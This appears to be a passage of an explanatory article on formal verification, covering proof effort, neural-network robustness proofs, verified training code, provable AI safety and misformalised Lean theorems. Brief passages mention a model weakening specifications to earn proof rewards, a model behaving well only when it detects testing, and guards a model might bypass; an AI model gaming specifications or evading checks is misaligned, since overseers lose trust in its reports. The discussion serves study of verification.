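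I think the objection is right that the effort shifts to the specification, but it doesn't follow that the total effort stays the same. CompCert took six person-years and seL4 took 22, mostly because people had to write the proofs. If models can now write them, the whole project can take much less work, even if the specification is the hardest task left.

De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is too strong, though it holds when someone other than the model has fixed the specification. If the model also writes the specification, and its developers reward it for finishing proofs, the easiest way to succeed is to specify less. Someone therefore has to review the specification, though it is often much shorter than the code. They also need tests for whatever it leaves out, such as speed, compression or the archive reader in lean-zip.

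A reviewer can look for gaps in a specification by asking a model for the most useless program that satisfies it. For the round-trip theorem, that program copies its input, and for the theorem about fees, it is a blockchain that accepts nothing. These examples show the reviewer what to specify or test next.

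## Can Lean or Rocq certify a neural network itself?

A trained neural network is a program too, but most of its behaviour depends on numbers set by training, so there is little readable code to compare with a specification. People have still formally proved that a network's outputs stay within given limits for every input in a given set, and that training code has properties such as computing the right gradients. Both are ordinary mathematical statements that Lean and Rocq can easily express.

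It is much harder to state formally that a network behaves well in general. Statistics provides a formal statement of low average error on new data from the same source as the test data, but there is no agreed way to state formally that a chatbot is harmless, which a proof would require.

### A network as a function

Simple networks alternate between two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. An activation function then changes each sum separately. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so relu(x) = max(x, 0). After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers.

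A tiny example is f(x) = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x). With Mathlib, one can define f and prove its exact range for inputs from 0 to 1:

```lean
noncomputable def relu (x : ℝ) : ℝ := max x 0

noncomputable def f (x : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  relu (2*x - 1) - relu x

theorem f_range (x : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ x) (h1 : x ≤ 1) :
    -1/2 ≤ f x ∧ f x ≤ 0 := by
  unfold f relu
  rcases le_total x (1/2) with h | h
  · rw [max_eq_right (by linarith), max_eq_left h0]
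    constructor <;> linarith
  · rw [max_eq_left (by linarith), max_eq_left h0]
    constructor <;> linarith
```

The proof splits the inputs at x = 1/2. Below that point 2x − 1 is negative, so f(x) = −x. Above it, f(x) = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1. Either way, f(x) lies between −1/2 and 0.

Writing out a network this way is impractical when it has a million weights. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library in which users define networks much as they would in the Python library PyTorch. The type of each array includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible dimensions. TorchLean turns the network into a graph of basic operations and can evaluate the same graph with real numbers, floating-point numbers or intervals.

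Using a single graph avoids the changes that exporting a network can introduce. Verification tools usually read an exported copy, which may, for example, pad an image differently at its edges. As with translated software, a proof about the copy may not apply to the network people run.

### Local robustness

Much of the work on verifying networks concerns local robustness. An image classifier computes a score z_k(x) for each class k and picks the class with the highest score. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make it pick a different class. The classifier is locally robust at an image x₀ of class y, with tolerance ε, if the following holds for every image x:

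if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then z_y(x) > z_k(x) for every k ≠ y.

Here xᵢ is a single colour value in the image, and ε is the most that any of these values may change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 3,072 colour values per image and ε = 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images, so testing cannot cover them all.

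A locally robust classifier can still be a poor one. For example, a network that puts every image in class y is robust at every image of that class. Local robustness also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so each image needs its own proof.

### Bounds and case splits

A lower bound on z_y that is greater than an upper bound on each of the other scores proves robustness. Interval arithmetic computes such bounds quickly, but they are often loose. For example, when x is in [0, 1], 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so relu(2x − 1) and relu(x) both lie in [0, 1]. Subtracting the intervals puts f(x) in [−1, 1], which is four times as wide as the exact range, [−1/2, 0]. The bound allows for relu(2x − 1) being 1 while relu(x) is 0, which no single x can produce.

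Splitting at x = 1/2 helps because each ReLU then either passes its input through or returns 0, so f is linear on each half. On the upper half, plain interval arithmetic puts relu(2x − 1) in [0, 1] and relu(x) in [1/2, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 1/2]. One still has to simplify the difference to x − 1 to get the tighter bound [−1/2, 0].

Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose a layer replaces two numbers a and b with a + b and a − b. Two such layers return 2a and 2b. If a and b lie in [−1, 1], the true outputs lie in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4], which is twice as wide as necessary, because it treats a + b and a − b as unrelated. This factor doubles with every two layers, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as necessary.

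Splitting into cases removes the looseness but soon requires a lot of computation. Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. Thirty such ReLUs give about a billion cases, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Loose bounds add unnecessary cases. If another layer applied ReLU to f(x), the result would always be 0, but the interval [−1, 1] would make a split seem necessary.

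The CROWN method gets tighter bounds by using linear formulas in x instead of fixed numbers. Let z = 2x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. On that range, relu(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which equals x. Since relu(x) = x here, f(x) ≤ x − x = 0, which is the exact upper bound.

For the lower bound, relu(z) ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this gives f(x) ≥ −x, and with α = 1 it gives f(x) ≥ x − 1. Both of these bounds can be as low as −1. But α = 1/2 gives f(x) ≥ (x − 1/2) − x = −1/2, which is the exact minimum. So with the right α, this network needs no splitting. Larger networks usually need good values of α and some splitting.

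### Searching outside the proof assistant

Finding a good α requires a search, but checking the bound for α = 1/2 takes one line of algebra. The number 1/2 is therefore a certificate. A fast, untrusted program can search for such values and for the splits, and a simple checker can confirm them.

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, is one of the fast programs. It computes linear bounds, and if they are inconclusive, it splits the problem into pieces and tries again. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

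The second-placed program, vibecheck, is a good example of why certificates are useful. Its developers had Claude Code write it over two months. In the competition, a program loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, but it does not have to supply a proof when it reports a property as proved. If every program made the same mistake, Ladner and colleagues might not find out.

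When a verifier splits a problem into cases, its certificate is a tree with one case at the end of each branch. A case usually ends in a set of linear inequalities that contradict each other. For example, suppose f(x) ≤ −0.6 for some x between 0.5 and 1. On that interval f(x) = x − 1, so x ≤ 0.4. Adding this to −x ≤ −0.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The certificate for a case consists of the multipliers used in the sum, here 1 and 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities contradict each other. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions for the multipliers, so that rounding cannot affect the check, and proves that with d variables at most d + 1 of the inequalities are needed.

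This approach began with the verifier Marabou. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that the checker only has to walk through the tree and add up inequalities. However, the tree may be enormous. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but some true properties, like some unsatisfiable formulas, probably have no short certificate.

Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have bugs and rounding errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rebuilt the checker in Imandra, a commercial proof assistant, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the use of Farkas' lemma.

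### What Lean has checked so far

TorchLean brings the same division of labour to Lean. George and colleagues tested it on 30 robustness problems for networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Program | Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| TorchLean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| TorchLean | CROWN with imported values of α | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
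| External verifier, ordinary processor | CROWN with optimised α | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External verifier, graphics processor | CROWN with optimised α | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

Lean confirmed fewer than half as many properties as the external verifier. Importing better values of α made Lean faster but did not let it prove more properties. George and colleagues suggest that proving more would also require tighter bounds on the inner layers, or case splits.

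"Proved" also means less for these six properties than for `f_range`. A compiled Lean program did the calculations in ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot compute with. The kernel therefore never accepted a separate theorem for each network, so users have to trust Lean's compiler, the processor's rounding and the Python script that imported the networks. George and colleagues have proved in Lean that interval bounds are sound for a range of operations, which makes a mistake in the method itself less likely.

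The other robustness test used a much simpler classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs, no hidden layers and only 650 adjustable numbers. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and TorchLean's checker confirmed that it was robust on 318 at ε = 0.02. Each check took only about 0.03 milliseconds, partly because the classifier has no ReLUs and so doesn't need the case splits that make larger networks difficult to check.

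### Verified training code

Errors in training code can be hard to notice because the network may still learn, but less well. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) illustrates how a proof can expose such errors. A programmer needs the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, the remaining goal is 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false except at x = 0. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the program.

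Selsam and his colleagues used this method to build Certigrad, a training system written in an early version of Lean. Many training methods use random samples, so the gradients they compute vary from one run to the next. Selsam and his colleagues proved that Certigrad's gradients are unbiased, meaning their average is the true gradient. They also trained a small network on images of handwritten digits. It learned as well as the same network in TensorFlow, a standard library, and each pass through the data took 7 percent longer.

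If a program added huge random errors that averaged out to zero, its gradient estimates would still be unbiased and satisfy the theorem, but training would fail. The proof was also about exact real numbers, while the program used floating-point numbers and an unverified matrix library. The team took standard facts of calculus as axioms, and at first deliberately left out some conditions needed to make them true. They later added these conditions, because a false axiom can make any theorem provable.

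A similar theorem in TorchLean states that backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gives the correct derivative for any graph whose individual operations have correct derivative rules. Backpropagation works backwards through the graph and adds up the contributions from every place where a value is used. The input x appears twice in f. At x = 3/4, relu(2x − 1) contributes a slope of 2 and relu(x) contributes −1, so the total is 1, which matches f(x) = x − 1. At x = 1/2, the slope of f jumps from −1 to 1, so f has no derivative there and the program has to follow a convention.

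Correct gradients do not guarantee a good network, because the training data may be poor or the training objective may reward the wrong thing.

### Average error on new data

A different kind of theorem deals with how a trained network performs on data it has not met before. Suppose somebody tests a finished network on m new examples, drawn independently from the same source as future inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most

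observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 1 percent, the extra term is about 1.5 percentage points. The bound doesn't require analysing the network's weights, so it applies to a network of any size. MLCert, published by Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart in 2019, brought guarantees about error on new data to Coq.

The formula does not apply to the examples used for training, because training chose the network to fit them. Using those examples requires a bound that holds for every network training could have produced. For a network with 100,000 one-byte weights and 60,000 training examples, the simplest such bound adds more than 200 percentage points, which makes it useless.

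Even the useful version covers only average performance. A network with an error rate of 1 percent could make all its errors on the inputs an attacker would choose. The kernel also cannot check that future inputs will come from the same source as the test data, because that is a claim about the world.

### Rounding errors

In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that attackers could exploit the small differences between exact and floating-point arithmetic to break robustness claims that verifiers had supposedly proved.

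The competition's organisers have had trouble with this too. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that satisfied the stated conditions to within a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output satisfies them only to within 10⁻⁴, the program still gets its points, but the result does not count against programs that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues specified which software versions to use so that others can reproduce the verdicts, but they acknowledge that a borderline case could still come out differently elsewhere.

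TorchLean includes a definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic inside Lean, and George and colleagues proved that its basic operations return the exact result, rounded, as long as nothing overflows. This arithmetic is slow. In one stage of building a neural controller, Python took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean using this arithmetic took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. Nobody has proved that any particular processor matches the definition. Graphics processors may add numbers in varying orders, and the floating-point standard largely leaves functions such as the exponential to software libraries, which can round differently.

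### From competition networks to language models

The competition gives a good idea of the sizes that specialised verifiers now attempt. These are some of the networks in its 2026 benchmarks:

| Task | Adjustable numbers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | About 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | About 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
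| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The numbers cover what the programs tried to prove, which may be much more than they could prove. The properties for VGG-16, for instance, involve changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and the smaller changes are much easier to handle.

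The third row is the most relevant to language models, which are also transformers. Its two networks have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The networks classify about 60 percent of images correctly. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion adjustable numbers, about 13 million times as many as these networks. Transformers are also harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size, because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input.

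Faster computers would not solve the whole problem, because robustness is harder to define for text. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that should alter the answer, while paraphrasing the whole sentence should leave the answer the same. The sentence classifier in the table takes 30 numbers as input, so a proof that its answer stays the same for all nearby inputs is useful only if someone can also show which sentences those inputs represent.

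### Should people try to prove AI systems safe?

Some researchers think that powerful AI systems will need such guarantees because tests may miss the most important failures. Testers try the inputs they can think of, but a system with millions of users will receive many others, and a capable model might behave well only when it can tell that it is being tested. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provable safety was the only way to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out a more detailed plan, which requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a checkable proof that the AI system will meet the specification.

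Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification. For example, the same explanation of which household cleaners produce poisonous gas when mixed can protect one reader and help another hurt someone. No condition on the text alone can separate these cases, so the specification would have to cover who is reading and what they will do. Any proof would then depend on the accuracy of the model of the world.

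Supporters can answer that many useful specifications are much narrower, and that one need not prove anything about the network at all. A small verified program can stand between the model and the outside world and check each action. Suppose a model controls a robot's speed:

```lean
def capSpeed (limit proposed : Nat) : Nat :=
  min proposed limit

theorem capSpeed_safe (limit proposed : Nat) :
    capSpeed limit proposed ≤ limit :=
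  Nat.min_le_right proposed limit
```

The theorem holds for every proposed speed, so it does not matter whether the number came from a network with two ReLUs or one with a trillion weights. This is de Bruijn's principle again, applied to actions instead of proofs. It also avoids most rounding problems.

A verified guard is a strong approach for systems whose dangerous actions go through a few narrow channels, such as a motor, a payment system or a network connection. People could build such guards now with the methods used for other verified software, though they would also need to show that the model cannot bypass them. The approach is much weaker for a chatbot or a general-purpose agent. A guard can stop a model from sending a payment, but to stop it from persuading a person to send one, the guard would have to judge the text, which again raises the problem of defining harm.

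## Does the formal statement say what the English sentence says?

Anyone who announces a theorem proved in Lean claims both that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and that it means the same as the English sentence in the announcement. The kernel can check only the first claim, because it never receives the English sentence, even if the Lean file includes it in a comment above the theorem. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) likewise notes that the kernel checks a proof against a formal statement but does not check whether the statement matches the intention behind it.

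The harm a misformalisation does depends on whether the formal statement is stronger or weaker than the English one. A proof of a stronger statement still establishes the English claim, but a proof of a weaker one may establish something much easier. The reverse holds for disproofs. Refuting a weaker statement also refutes the English claim, while refuting a stronger one leaves the original question open.

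A proof can sometimes establish more than its formal statement claims. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements in Lean, started at Google DeepMind, of which 1,642 are open problems. Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove one of them, Erdős Problem 124. An unintended assumption made the formal version too weak, but Aristotle's proof never used that assumption, so it also proved the version without it.

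### Ways to state the wrong theorem

The simplest mistake is to leave out a condition. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. So this version is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 2 < n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Sometimes the source leaves the condition out too. In his list of open problems, the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets A and B that each contain at least N^0.49 of the numbers from 1 to N, and asks whether some number in A and some number in B must have a composite sum. Green meant the question for large N, as any number theorist would assume, but the first version in Formal Conjectures covered every N from 1 upwards. When N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. A model could have used that one case to disprove the formal statement without answering Green's question.

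Swapping the order of "for every" and "there exists" also changes the meaning. `∀ m, ∃ n, m < n` means that every number has a larger one, which is true of the natural numbers. `∃ n, ∀ m, m < n` would require a single number larger than all numbers, including itself. This mistake can be hard to see in Lean, because a file may introduce a variable many lines before the theorem that uses it. Erdős Problem 944 concerns whether certain graphs exist that need at least four colours. An early formal version fixed the set of vertices in advance, so it required such a graph on every possible set, including a set with one vertex, where no graph needs four colours.

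If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the theorem applies to nothing. Naskręcki gives a formal "proof" that primes greater than 2 are odd, which assumes that p is prime and that p = 4. No such p exists, so the proof is short, and the same assumptions would also prove that p is even. The contradiction can be much harder to spot in a theorem with a dozen technical assumptions. Constructing one example that satisfies all the assumptions is a good precaution.

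A definition may also fail to match its name. Formal Conjectures once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which the coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every natural number i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients of powers above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. The corrected version requires odd coefficients only for powers up to the degree.

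Names can be even more misleading than that. In September 2025, someone in the Lean community's Zulip chat reviewed an attempted Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One proposition, named `main_outline_available`, was defined as `True`, so proving it established nothing. A theorem named `RH` was correct and easy to prove, but it required a symmetry between the points s and 1 − s. The zeta function lacks this symmetry, since it is 0 at −2 and about 1.202 at 3, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

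### Default values

In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type. Division takes two real numbers, so it must return something when the second is 0, and Mathlib's choice is 0. Subtraction of natural numbers must return a natural number, so 2 − 3 is also 0. All of these are therefore theorems:

```lean
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
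example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 < n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

The last one states that "n − 1 is less than n" does not hold for every natural number. It fails at n = 0, where both sides are 0. The inequality holds for every integer.

These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent. Lean's `/` is a different function from ordinary division, and the two agree whenever the divisor is not 0. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) note in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that Coq and Isabelle use the same convention. It saves users from having to prove that the divisor is non-zero every time they write a fraction. They need that proof only for theorems that depend on it, such as x/x = 1, and not for (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which holds for every c.

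A formula can look exactly like the intended one but mean something else at a single point. The third example would be false in ordinary mathematics, where no number has a reciprocal of 0. Formal Conjectures had a similar problem in its definition of groups of polynomial growth, which required the number of elements reachable in n steps to be at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. At n = 0, only the identity is reachable, so the count is 1, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. As a result, only finite groups could meet the definition. The corrected version applies the bound only when n > 0.

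Defaults can also force people to state a condition they might have forgotten. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, consider a system whose output is y = φθ, where φ is a known input and θ an unknown number. The natural estimate of θ is y/φ. If φ is 0, y is also 0, and Lean computes the estimate as 0/0 = 0 whatever θ is. So the theorem that the estimate equals θ is false unless it assumes φ ≠ 0.

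One can avoid default values by making a function return either a number or "none". Naskręcki does this for expressions that contain logarithms, so that a theorem applies only where the expression has a value in the ordinary sense. But every later definition and proof then has to handle "none".

### The Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib

Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof used, is short. With its conditions slightly rearranged, it reads:

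```lean
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
  s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line introduces a complex number s, other than 1, at which the zeta function is 0. The next line excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, written as −2(n + 1) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean converts n to a complex number, so the natural-number rule for subtraction doesn't apply. The last line concludes that the real part of s is 1/2. Because `s.re` is a real number, Lean interprets `1 / 2` as the real number 0.5, rather than as 0, which it would be in the natural numbers.

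The meaning of the formal statement depends mostly on how `riemannZeta` is defined. For s with a real part greater than 1, zeta is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, but the hypothesis concerns points where this series does not converge absolutely, and Mathlib sets such sums to 0 by default. If `riemannZeta` were defined by the series alone, it would be 0 at s = 3/4, for example, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would be false merely because of that default.

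Loeffler and Stoll instead define the function in three steps:

1. Λ₀(s) is the integral from t = 1 to infinity of (t^(s/2) + t^((1−s)/2)) · (θ(it) − 1)/(2t), where θ(it) is the sum of e^(−πn²t) over all integers n. This integral converges for every s.
2. Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).
3. ζ(s) = π^(s/2) Λ(s) / Γ(s/2), with a separate value at s = 0. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to complex numbers.

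Mathlib's definition of zeta relies on two default values at s = −2, −4 and so on. In ordinary mathematics, Γ(s/2) is infinite at these points, which is why zeta is 0 there. Mathlib sets the gamma function to 0 at these points and defines division by 0 to give 0, so the result happens to be correct. The same defaults would give 0 at s = 0, where the true value is −1/2, so the definition sets that value separately.

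The other place is s = 1, where zeta has no value in ordinary mathematics. In step 2, 1/(1 − 1) is 0 by default, so Mathlib's zeta has some value at 1 that nobody deliberately chose. When Loeffler first announced the formal statement, it did not exclude s = 1. If the value there were 0, then 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would be false. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out this problem in an online discussion.

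The value, which took a delicate calculation to find, is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Loeffler and Stoll then proved in Lean that it is not 0, so the original statement had been correct by luck. The condition s ≠ 1 in the current version is therefore redundant, but it means readers don't need to know this value.

### Testing a definition with theorems

A reader who distrusts the three steps can look at what people have proved about the result. Loeffler and Stoll added proofs to Mathlib of Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6, his product over the primes, the functional equation relating ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s), and the fact that ζ has no zeros with real part 1 or more.

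The functional equation is a better test than the first two. The faulty definition, which uses the series alone, would pass those two because the series converges wherever they apply. It would fail the functional equation, which requires ζ(−1) to be −1/12.

For zeta, an even better method is for a number theorist to read two Mathlib theorems and ignore the integral. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the series where the real part of s exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. Complex analysis shows that these two properties determine every value of the function except the one at s = 1, which the formal hypothesis excludes.

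Another test is to compare the statement with one that other people wrote. Gomes and Kontorovich, in *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, use the alternating series η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which converges whenever the real part of s is positive. They state the hypothesis as the claim that every zero of η with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Since η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s))ζ(s), and the first factor is 0 only at points with real part 1, η and ζ have the same zeros in that strip. This version does not have to exclude the trivial zeros or s = 1, or extend zeta beyond its series. Loeffler and Stoll wrote in 2025 that it would be interesting to prove the two formal versions equivalent, but they had not tried.

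One can also check a formal statement by deriving familiar consequences from it. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland checked whether Alpöge's proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Jeffrey Lagarias found an especially elementary equivalent in 2002. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true if and only if σ(n) ≤ H + e^H log H for every n ≥ 1. For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.8.

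A Lean proof that Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis implies this inequality would show that the formal statement is at least as strong as Riemann's. That direction matters once somebody has proved the formal statement, because the proof would establish Riemann's version even if the formal statement were stronger than his.

### Error rates in formal problem sets

Most formal statements get less attention than the Riemann hypothesis. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution to Formal Conjectures, but contributors have still had to fix 291 misformalisations, which the project sorts by cause.

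| Cause | Example | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The formaliser left out or changed part of the source | Fixing the vertices before choosing the graph | 140 (48%) |
| The formaliser overlooked how Lean represents something | Coefficients above a polynomial's degree | 103 (35%) |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | Green's question about large N | 23 (8%) |
| The statement changed as people repeated it | "At most ℵ₀" became "exactly ℵ₀" | 15 (5%) |
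| Lean grouped the symbols in an unexpected way | A closing bracket in the wrong place | 9 (3%) |
| The source itself contained a mathematical error | A missing upper bound in Erdős Problem 728 | 1 (0.3%) |

These figures cover only the errors that somebody noticed. People soon notice a mistake that makes an open problem trivial, because an automatic prover solves the problem and someone asks why it was so easy. If the problem is still hard despite the mistake, the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody proves the statement and compares it with the source.

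An audit of a fixed sample gives a better idea of the rate. *Formal Conjectures* reports that at least 14 of 100 statements in one of its test sets were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could give a prover undeserved credit. The sample contained no open problems, and half of it was textbook results, basic facts and sanity checks, so the rate for research statements alone could well be higher.

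Older problem sets have had worse flaws. miniF2F consists of 488 school and olympiad problems, and the best provers now solve over 99 percent of its formal versions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports discrepancies between the formal and English versions of more than half the problems. Some formal versions were simpler than the originals. For example, a problem that asks for a number becomes easier if the formal statement supplies the number and asks only for a proof.

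They also tested models on the whole task of reading the English problem, formalising it and proving it. The best result was about 36 percent of problems solved, although researchers had reported success rates of 97 percent for formalising and 69 percent for proving. If both figures had measured what they appeared to and the failures were unrelated, the combination should have solved about 67 percent. With corrected statements, the best result rose to 70 percent.

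Adamczewski chose conjectures about integer sequences for OEIS Open partly to reduce this risk, since they usually involve only integers and elementary operations. A Gemini-based agent had formalised them. Fewer definitions can be wrong in such statements, though the natural-number conventions still apply.

### Automatic formalisation

Naskręcki separates two tasks that are both called "autoformalisation": finding a formal proof of a fixed formal statement, and writing the statement. Lean can check whether a model's proof succeeds, but it can check a model's statement only for type errors, and all the wrong statements in this section type-check.

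In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model translated about 25 percent of a sample of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle. In 2025 Auguste Poiroux and colleagues reported a success rate of up to 45 percent for undergraduate mathematics in Lean, and worse results for research mathematics when the model lacked the surrounding definitions. Those figures are out of date. Most new submissions to Formal Conjectures now involve AI tools, and models routinely formalise whole research papers.

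Claude formalised all the results in *Low moments of sums of extended Rademacher random multiplicative functions* (2026), a number theory paper, along with two theorems by Adam Harper on which they depend. The printed statement of one lower bound is slightly weaker than the formal one, which the paper says was for clarity and brevity. This mismatch is harmless because the formal statement implies the printed one, but neither a compiler nor a list of axioms would have revealed it.

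More recent figures for proofs come from the test set with the 14 unfaithful statements, which measures how often a system can prove a given formal statement, usually one with a known informal proof. Claude Opus 5 proved 39 percent of the set in one attempt without tools, and 68 percent when it could run Lean and revise its work. An experimental version of Google's AlphaProof Nexus proved 66 percent, costing up to $100 per problem. The set has only 100 problems, so the difference between 68 and 66 percent is too small to mean much. These results also don't measure how often the models would have written the statements correctly.

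### How people score faithfulness

**Expert judgement.** The usual standard is the judgement of someone who knows both the subject and Lean. Such people are scarce, and they make mistakes. The 14 unfaithful statements had all passed expert review, and the gap at s = 1 was in a statement by a number theorist. *ReForm* (Guoxin Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports semantic errors in up to 38.5 percent of the statements formalised by human experts for existing benchmarks. Any other method tested against expert labels inherits some of these errors.

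Experts also have to decide what to do when the source is wrong. Mejari and colleagues formalised a lemma from Lennart Ljung's standard textbook on system identification, about recovering random noise from a filtered signal. They found that it holds with probability one but fails for some noise sequences, although its wording may suggest that it holds for all of them. A literal translation would be false, so a correct one has to depart from the text. Formal Conjectures has had such cases too. After several people tried to formalise Erdős Problem 978, the maintainer of the Erdős problems website added conditions to the English version.

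**Provable equivalence.** If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can try to prove that the new version implies it and vice versa. Success is strong evidence, but failure may only mean that the prover was too weak. There is also a less obvious difficulty, which is that any two theorems are equivalent:

```lean
example : 2 + 2 = 4 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => rfl⟩
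```

Some programs score a formal translation by trying to prove it equivalent to a reference translation. Any two true statements imply each other, so a powerful prover would accept "2 + 2 = 4" as a translation of "√2 is irrational". Scoring programs avoid this by allowing only simple proof steps, so that a proof has to use one statement to obtain the other. Poiroux and colleagues tested such a program, BEq+, on 3,752 labelled examples and found that its results correlated strongly with human judgement. The restriction makes it reject some correct translations that differ a lot in form from the reference. And if the reference is wrong, a translation with the same mistake is marked correct.

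A second model can translate the formal statement back into English, and a person or another model can compare the translation with the original. Naskręcki used OpenAI's Codex for this in a project with 100 public theorems. People who don't know Lean can take part in the comparison. But the translating model may rely on names instead of definitions, and would probably describe the faulty `IsEven` as "n is even". Translation also hides default values. "n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n" accurately describes the Lean statement, which is false because Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers. It also describes the true statement somebody meant to formalise, if they take 0 − 1 to be −1.

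**A model as judge.** The easiest method is to give a model the English and formal statements and ask whether they match. *FormalAlign* (2024) tested how often automatic judges picked the faithful formal statement over candidates with deliberate errors. GPT-4 scored 89 percent on an easy set but 64 percent on miniF2F problems, and a model trained for the task scored 99 and 66 percent. Current models should do better. These scores measure how well a judge detects planted errors, which is not quite the same as how well it agrees with experts on real ones.

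An imperfect check becomes much less reliable when a model can try repeatedly. *Herald* (2024) reports that a translation model succeeded on 93 percent of miniF2F test problems, counting a problem as a success if at least one of 128 attempts passed an automatic check based on translating the formal statement back into English. Suppose such a check wrongly accepts 2 percent of bad translations, and a model produces 128 bad ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92 percent. Herald's check may have had a different error rate, but such a result is hard to interpret without knowing that rate.

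Provers can supplement all four methods. Formal Conjectures regularly runs AlphaProof on its statements and their negations, and most of the problems AlphaProof solves turn out to be misformalised. This works well for finding statements that are accidentally false or trivial, but it cannot detect a statement that differs from the intended one and is about as hard to prove.

### Practical remedies

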